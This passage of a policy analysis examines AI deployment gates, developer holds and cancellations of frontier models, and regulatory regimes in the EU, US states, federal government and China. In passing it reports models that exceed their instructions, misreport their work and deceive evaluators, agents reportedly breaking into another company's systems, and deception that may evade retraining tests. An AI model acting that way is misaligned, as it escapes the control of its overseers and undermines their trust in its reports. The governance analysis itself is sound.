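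Outsiders can seldom follow a fault from discovery to repair in this much detail. The full product would have refused the requests even before the repair, because its filters were working, but it now has a second layer of protection. SecureBio's final report covered biological risks, so it can't show whether OpenAI fixed the deception that had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Barez had warned in September that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem doesn't necessarily fix its cause. He wanted evidence that an improvement would hold beyond those tests.

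It is also unclear how closely GPT-6.2 Astra is related to the cancelled model. OpenAI could have retrained GPT-6.1 Astra, gone back to an earlier version, or started a new training run. Fifty days is short for a completely new model, but OpenAI may have been working on it before the cancellation. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which OpenAI published on October 26, covers a model called GPT-6.1 Terra and has sections on respecting warnings and avoiding deception. Terra shares the number 6.1 with the cancelled Astra, but the name alone doesn't show whether the two models have anything else in common.

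### What can a developer do with a refused model?

When a developer decides not to release a model, the best use of that model depends on why it failed. Restricted access suits a model that is dangerous mainly because people could misuse it, like Claude Mythos Preview, since a vetted hospital or software company is unlikely to use it for an attack. The developer also learns how the model behaves in real work before everyone has it. Restricted access helps much less when a model ignores instructions, because it will ignore a vetted customer's instructions too. OpenAI therefore had less reason to offer GPT-6.1 Astra to selected partners than Anthropic had to offer them Mythos Preview.

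Developers who hold a model back most often fix the problem and retest. The fix is easier to trust when it is outside the model. In August, OpenAI kept Astra's cyber skills and strengthened the protections around them, which testers can attack directly. Training deception out of a model is harder to verify, because a model that has learned to deceive more skilfully may get the same scores as one that has become honest.

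A model that exceeds its instructions, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, is a poor choice for internal use. Jain said OpenAI wanted its development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company" or in a released product. That is the right standard, but she didn't say in that statement whether staff kept using GPT-6.1 Astra after the cancellation. A developer that decides not to release a model should announce at the same time whether it will use the model internally.

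Abandoning a model is the firmest outcome, but it is hard to distinguish from the others. A company that cancels a release may keep the model's weights on its servers, and its engineers can reuse the training data, methods or weights in the next version. Some reuse is good, because developers should learn from what went wrong. Still, a company that cancels one version and releases a close relative under a new number has effectively repaired and retested the original. To show that it has abandoned a model, a developer would have to identify which later models descend from it, or delete the weights and let an outsider confirm the deletion.

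### Were these ordinary product delays?

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra can look like a routine product delay. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna in the same month, so its customers already had new models, and a newer Astra was ready seven weeks after the cancellation. Beaumont described the decision as a delay. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product, because a business that lets an agent handle its accounts wants honest reports even if no catastrophe is possible.

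The second training pause may also help explain the cancellation. It was still in force on September 28, and if it covered GPT-6.1 Astra, engineers may not have been able to retrain the model in time for October. OpenAI didn't give this as a reason, but it could have made the cancellation easier to accept. The announcement also came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when looking cautious was useful, but the *Wall Street Journal* broke the story, so OpenAI may not have chosen the date.

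However, a senior OpenAI employee publicly gave safety as the reason and named the two areas in which the model had become worse. A company with an ordinary scheduling problem would have little reason to tell customers that its next model was more deceptive. The model was also reportedly better at finishing long tasks, which many of those customers would pay for. I think OpenAI probably cancelled it for both safety and product reasons, since the same faults mattered for both.

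Claude Mythos Preview and the August hold on Astra are harder to explain as product delays. In both cases the developer was worried about the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws, which many customers wanted and security companies would gladly pay for. Axios reported that OpenAI voluntarily told the US government about its plan to delay Astra, which is unusual for a product that is merely late. OpenAI also stopped training on several models, not only the one closest to launch.

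### Why a few refusals don't give a rate

These cases show that an AI developer can hold a model back. One company cancelled a release planned for the following month, and another kept a valuable model from most of its customers. Both decisions are evidence that commercial pressure doesn't always prevail, but they don't show how often a gate stops an unsafe model.

Outsiders can't judge a developer's gate by how many models it has refused unless they also know how many unsafe models the developer built, including those that passed. Suppose a careful developer's gate catches nine in ten unsafe models and a careless developer's catches one in ten. The careful developer builds one unsafe model and very likely refuses it. The careless one builds ten, refuses one and releases nine. Outsiders see one cancelled model from each, and the careless developer may even look better if it announces its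 refusal more prominently.

Outsiders don't know how many times developers have refused to release a model. OpenAI announced its two-week pause in August after it had taken place. The public learned of GPT-6.1 Astra's cancellation from a newspaper, even though that model had a planned release date. A developer could easily abandon a model that nobody outside the company has heard of. It may prefer to keep quiet, because disclosing a refusal can reveal that it has built something alarming or fallen behind a competitor.

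Companies also have a reason to publicise refusals that make them look responsible and end well. Any hidden refusals may therefore have hurt their developers more than the known ones did, though there may be none. Every 2026 hold in the opening table ended, or was followed by the release of a similar model, within about two months. These holds are some evidence that a developer will accept a delay of that length, but hardly any evidence that it would obey a refusal lasting a year while its competitors kept releasing models.

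Developers could make the record more informative without revealing technical secrets. Each could publish yearly figures for how many models had reached its gate, how many it had released, held or refused, and how long each hold had lasted. It would have to count models intended only for internal use and explain when two versions counted as one model. An outside auditor could check the figures against the company's log of attempts. Outsiders would then know how often the gate had stopped a release, though not how many of the released models were unsafe.

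## How do regulators enforce deployment gates?

A developer can turn away an outside auditor unless the law requires it to cooperate. Governments have three main powers over products that might be dangerous. They can require approval before release, hold a company to its own published rules, or order it to withdraw a product already on sale.

These powers differ most in what happens when the regulator does nothing. Under an approval rule, the product stays off the market, so the company has to produce the evidence. Under the other two, the product stays on sale while the regulator builds a case. A regulator that enforces a company's own rules is also limited by how strict the company chose to make them.

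### Approval before release

US drug law shows how approval works, partly because Congress first tried a weaker system. Until 1962, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In September 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey received an application for the sedative thalidomide. She thought the safety evidence was poor, but she could keep the drug off the market only by repeatedly finding the application incomplete before each 60-day period ended. Doctors abroad then linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application in March 1962. That year, Congress ended automatic approval and required companies to show that their drugs were effective as well as safe.

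A company can no longer sell a new drug just because the FDA hasn't objected to it. The agency must refuse a drug if the company's tests don't show that it is safe, or if there is too little information to decide. It does this with a "complete response letter", which lists what is wrong with the application. The company can fix the problems and resubmit, withdraw the application, or ask for a hearing. If it does nothing for a year, the FDA may treat the application as withdrawn.

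The FDA often uses its power to refuse approval. Sacks and colleagues (2014) studied 302 applications for new kinds of drugs between 2000 and 2012. The agency approved half of them at the first attempt and another 71 after at least one resubmission, with a median delay of 435 days. About a quarter had not been approved by the end of the study. In 2024, the FDA approved 50 novel drugs, 13 of which had needed more than one round of review. The 2024 count leaves out drugs that were never approved, so it understates how often the agency refuses.

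Companies are less open about refusals than the FDA is. Lurie and colleagues (2015) compared 61 of the FDA's refusal letters with the companies' press releases. In 32 of the letters, the FDA asked for a new clinical trial, but companies disclosed only about 19 of these requests. The FDA began publishing large batches of the letters in 2025. An AI regulator could publish its refusals from the start, with technical secrets removed.

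### What delay costs

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case against strict drug approval in 1973. Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the 1962 law and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman blamed most of the fall on the law and found little sign that it had kept out ineffective drugs in particular. He estimated that the law's net effect on patients was like a 5% to 10% tax on their drug spending.

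One reply is that drug research was becoming less productive everywhere. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain, which had looser rules. By that comparison, the law explains some of the decline but not most of it. Another reply is that a count of new drugs exaggerates what patients lost, because the FDA reviewed more than 3,400 products from before 1962 and found about 30% ineffective for their stated uses.

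Neither reply removes the harm caused by delay. A patient who dies waiting for a good drug is much harder to identify than one who dies from a bad drug, which gives regulators a reason to be too cautious. Delay could matter even more for AI, because a model may be outdated within a year while a drug can stay useful for decades. But a dangerous model can harm people who never chose to use it, for example by helping someone attack a hospital's computers, while a dangerous drug mainly harms the people who take it. Delay is therefore a strong argument against making every model wait for approval, but a weaker one against making the few most dangerous models wait.

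### When the maker certifies itself

How well an approval rule works also depends on who does the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft before airlines can fly it, but it lets the manufacturer's employees do much of the work on its behalf. For the Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA delegated most of the certification plans to Boeing.

The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilots' command. Boeing designed MCAS for rare high-speed conditions, then extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far, even though MCAS relied on a single sensor. Key FAA officials did not learn of the change, and Boeing later admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October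 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

The House transportation committee concluded in 2020 that the FAA had delegated too much to Boeing. It cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of responding employees who did certification work reported undue pressure. Earlier in 2020, an expert committee appointed by the transport secretary had found that delegation was generally effective and that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. The MAX case shows that a regulator with full legal power to refuse approval can still fail to learn the fact that would have made it refuse. It doesn't show that delegation always fails, since airliners had become extremely safe under the same kind of delegation.

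The FAA was also slow to withdraw the Boeing 737 MAX from service. After the first crash, the agency estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, later than China and the European Union, and kept it grounded for 20 months. Withdrawing a product disrupts the customers who rely on it, so regulators tend to want more evidence to withdraw a product than to delay its introduction.

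### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The law presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. Providers don't need anyone's approval before releasing such a model, but they must test it (including by attacking it), reduce its systemic risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents.

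The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how to comply. Companies that sign this voluntary code agree to define measurable levels of risk in advance, add a safety margin, and proceed with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. If they don't, they must take measures such as withholding, restricting or recalling the model "as necessary", add safeguards, and assess the risks again. Like the frameworks it governs, the code doesn't limit how many times a company can repeat this process.

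The company also makes the release decision itself. By the day of release, it must submit a report to the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and what would make that reasoning no longer hold. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends an interim report with the main reasons without delay. The AI Office could receive most of the evidence three weeks after the public gets the model.

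Some of the code's other terms are stricter. As Samwald and colleagues describe them, an executive who monitors systemic risk should not also run research or product development. Companies may not train their models on outside evaluators' tests without permission. They also agree not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow certain rules, and they generally can't delay publication of those evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. These terms address several of the pressures that weaken gates, but they apply to evaluations after release.

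The EU AI Office's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three steps: the office can demand documents, then evaluate the model itself, with access that can include source code, and then request changes. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, those changes can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. The office can order new safeguards only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, so the burden of proof is on the regulator. For a withdrawal, the article requires only that it be "necessary and appropriate".

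According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider that ignores such a request can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, Christoph puts the maximum above €9 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

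Suppose a developer has a turnover of €30 billion and would lose €500 million by withdrawing a model from Europe. The maximum fine is €900 million. If the company cares only about money, it will withdraw the model only if it thinks the chance of the maximum fine is above about 56%. The Commission's record with online platforms suggests a decision could also take a long time. It opened a case against X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and took two years to issue its first fine, which is longer than most frontier models stay current.

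The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 2026, left these powers in place. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the package postponed the separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. The package also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The draft that Christoph analysed in May also gave the AI Office more work, including sole supervision of many products that companies build on their own models.

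So far, the AI Office has used only the first of its powers, requesting information. It sent its first formal requests on August 24, with extra questions about models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) counts more than 30 recipients but dates the requests a week later. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how they had changed their practices and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). No fine or model withdrawal appears to have followed by early December.

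The AI Office may not find out in time. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July. The office is also short of staff. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) puts its staff at 145, with 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in the compliance team. The Commission has proposed 38 more. Meta hasn't signed the code. The Act still binds it, but the office has to check its compliance without the code's detailed promises.

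### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risk and the role of any outside evaluators. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

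California's SB 53 lets the attorney general sue a company for breaking its own framework, failing to publish or report what the law requires, or making false statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't let anyone block a release. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. A company that writes a lax framework and follows it has complied, even if its model is dangerous. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have forbidden the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required annual audits. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, arguing that it applied strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether people used the model in high-risk settings.

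On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to assess AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors by 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits that the law covers. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) and Xinhua describe rules for who may audit and how. Neither mentions a requirement to pass an audit before release, although the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests a general duty to have models audited. The laws could still make a pre-release audit requirement easier to introduce, because a state can't sensibly demand audits until there are qualified auditors.

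New York came closer to creating a legal gate. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended version drops the ban and closely follows California's law. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so regulators have not yet enforced it.

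Even the original ban would have relied on the developer's judgement at release. The state could have sued afterwards, but a company that honestly thought its model's risk was reasonable would have released the model. The two states' laws mainly give outsiders information and let regulators punish dishonesty.

### Washington and Beijing

No US federal law requires a developer to get approval before releasing a frontier model. The federal government tests some models under voluntary agreements, and the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September isn't binding. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of light regulation. The order can't repeal state laws, but the threat of lawsuits may make states more cautious.

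Mills reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a federal bill in September to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A violation lasting a year could cost about $91 million, far more than under California's law. OpenAI now asks for binding rules too. Writing for the company in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and that Congress should require common tests and independent assessments. Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' worries about AI, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. That may improve the chances of a law, but Trump could still veto one.

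China already has an approval rule, though for a different danger. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services that can influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. In practice, a chatbot needs approval from the Cyberspace Administration of China before its public launch. Baidu showed its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only at the end of August, after the government cleared the first group of services. Regulators have since registered hundreds more.

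To pass the tests in a 2024 Chinese technical standard, a model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of at least 300 questions that it should refuse, and at most 5% of questions that it should answer. Measuring both errors is good practice because it stops a model from passing by refusing everything. But the questions are largely about political content, discrimination and other unlawful speech. Allowing a model to answer 1 in 20 requests for help with a biological weapon would be much too lax. The rule also doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally. China's government has also published voluntary guidance on dangers such as loss of control, and it plans broader AI legislation. It could enforce a stricter standard through its existing system, but writing that standard would be harder.

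| Jurisdiction | Can anyone block a release? | On what evidence? | Maximum penalty | Used by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Not by withholding approval; the Commission can request restriction or withdrawal | Documents and its own evaluation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Information requests only |
| California | No | A broken framework, a missing report or a false statement | $1 million per violation | No public penalty known |
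| New York | No | Much the same as California | $1 million, then $3 million | Not yet in force |
| US federal | No general power | None required by law | None specific to frontier models | Voluntary testing only |
| China | Yes, for public services | The company's security assessment, mainly about content | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws | Yes, for hundreds of services; refusals are rarely public |

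### Do enforceable promises become vaguer?

A law that punishes a company for breaking its own framework gives the company's lawyers a reason to remove specific commitments from the framework. If a company promises not to release a model that fails more than 1 in 1,000 tests, anyone with the results can prove a violation. A violation is harder to prove if the company promises only to reduce risk to an "appropriate" level.

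A dispute in February 2026 showed how much a framework's wording matters. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the group believed the Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity. It denied the violation, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that combined strong cyber skills with the ability to work alone for long periods. Either reading might be right, and in a lawsuit the ambiguity would probably help the company that wrote the text.

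Anthropic and OpenAI now each keep a separate document for legal compliance. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that might go beyond legal requirements or differ from them. Two months later, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, which was in the voluntary policy. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach and said the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties.

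OpenAI's two documents differ in both directions:

| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal role | Voluntary | The company's framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the EU code |
| Smallest disaster it covers | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
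| Dangers | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Those, plus nuclear and radiological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control |
| Condition for release | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Remaining risk is at "acceptable" levels, or further measures sufficiently minimize it |
| Condition for development | A Critical model needs specified safeguards | Development "may be approved" if the risk is acceptable |

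The compliance document covers smaller disasters and more kinds of danger, largely because the law defines them, but it is weaker on what has to happen next. It doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, and OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". As an example of past caution, the document notes that the company has treated models as dangerous when it could not rule the danger out, but it doesn't promise that the company will keep doing so. The company "may" consult outside experts. It only has to publish changes to the document, with reasons, within 30 days after making them.

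This fits the theory that developers make vaguer promises when those promises are legally enforceable, but it doesn't establish it, because most developers' frameworks, including OpenAI's, were already vague before SB 53 took effect. A company may also have legitimate reasons to write a separate document. The laws use their own definitions, and the company may want to experiment with its internal rules without risking a lawsuit each time. Comparing many developers' frameworks before and after they became enforceable would provide better evidence.

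Regulators can limit the problem by specifying what a framework must contain. The EU code does this to some extent by requiring measurable risk levels, and a law could also require a maximum failure rate, a limit on the number of attempts and a named decision-maker. A regulator could then reject a vague framework before the first model reached the gate. California requires a framework to cover certain topics but doesn't assign anyone to approve its standards.

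### The argument over mandatory audits

The simplest way to give a deployment gate legal force would be to require an independent audit before release and let a regulator block any model that fails. Supporters usually want this only for the largest developers. The main argument for it is that caution puts a company at less of a disadvantage when its rivals must pass the same audit. An audit would also replace the company's own assurances with an independent check. In November, several advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, because the most demanding duties still rest on "self-declarations", as Uuk reports.

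Opponents reply that nobody knows what tests a model should have to pass. Ziosi and colleagues found no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier AI, and most existing standards for AI risk management date from before general-purpose models. Without a good standard, auditors may just check that the paperwork is complete, and their approval could lead customers to trust a dangerous model. This is a serious objection to a detailed checklist, but it is less persuasive against requiring a safety case that an independent reviewer tries to break. Congress required evidence that drugs worked before researchers had settled the best ways to run and monitor trials, and the requirement helped improve those methods.

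Limited staff also make enforcement difficult. In a 2025 statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters said they had written the EU code for about 5 to 15 providers and warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the Act's computing threshold. If the AI Office's 38 safety staff did nothing but review models, each review could take about 15 person-months at 30 models a year, but only about six person-weeks at 300. A capability threshold would limit the number of models better than a computing threshold, but someone would have to test each model to know whether it had crossed the threshold.

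Large developers might also use audits against smaller competitors that can't afford compliance staff. OpenAI's support for binding rules deserves some suspicion for this reason, although Lehane asks that the rules exempt startups and apply only to "the handful" of laboratories building the most capable systems. Xinhua reports that the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, objected to California's auditor laws because separate state rules could fragment the market while national and international standards were still being developed. This objection supports a single federal audit more than it supports having no audit.

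The most defensible version would apply only to models that might have crossed a dangerous capability threshold. Before release, the developer would submit its safety case, its log of attempts and access to the model. An evaluator that the developer neither chose nor paid would run its own tests, because Boeing's regulator was hampered by seeing mostly what Boeing's staff passed on. The regulator would then approve, refuse or hold the model, and publish its verdict. It would need a target date to keep reviews from dragging on, but a missed date should not mean automatic approval, because that would bring back the rule that Kelsey had to hold off with repeated letters.

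Such a law would still not cover the danger from a model's use inside the company, which remains even if the model is never released. California's reports on internal use give the state some information about this risk, but no power to stop it. A legal gate would also have to apply before large-scale internal deployment, which means giving a regulator access to a company's research while it is still secret.
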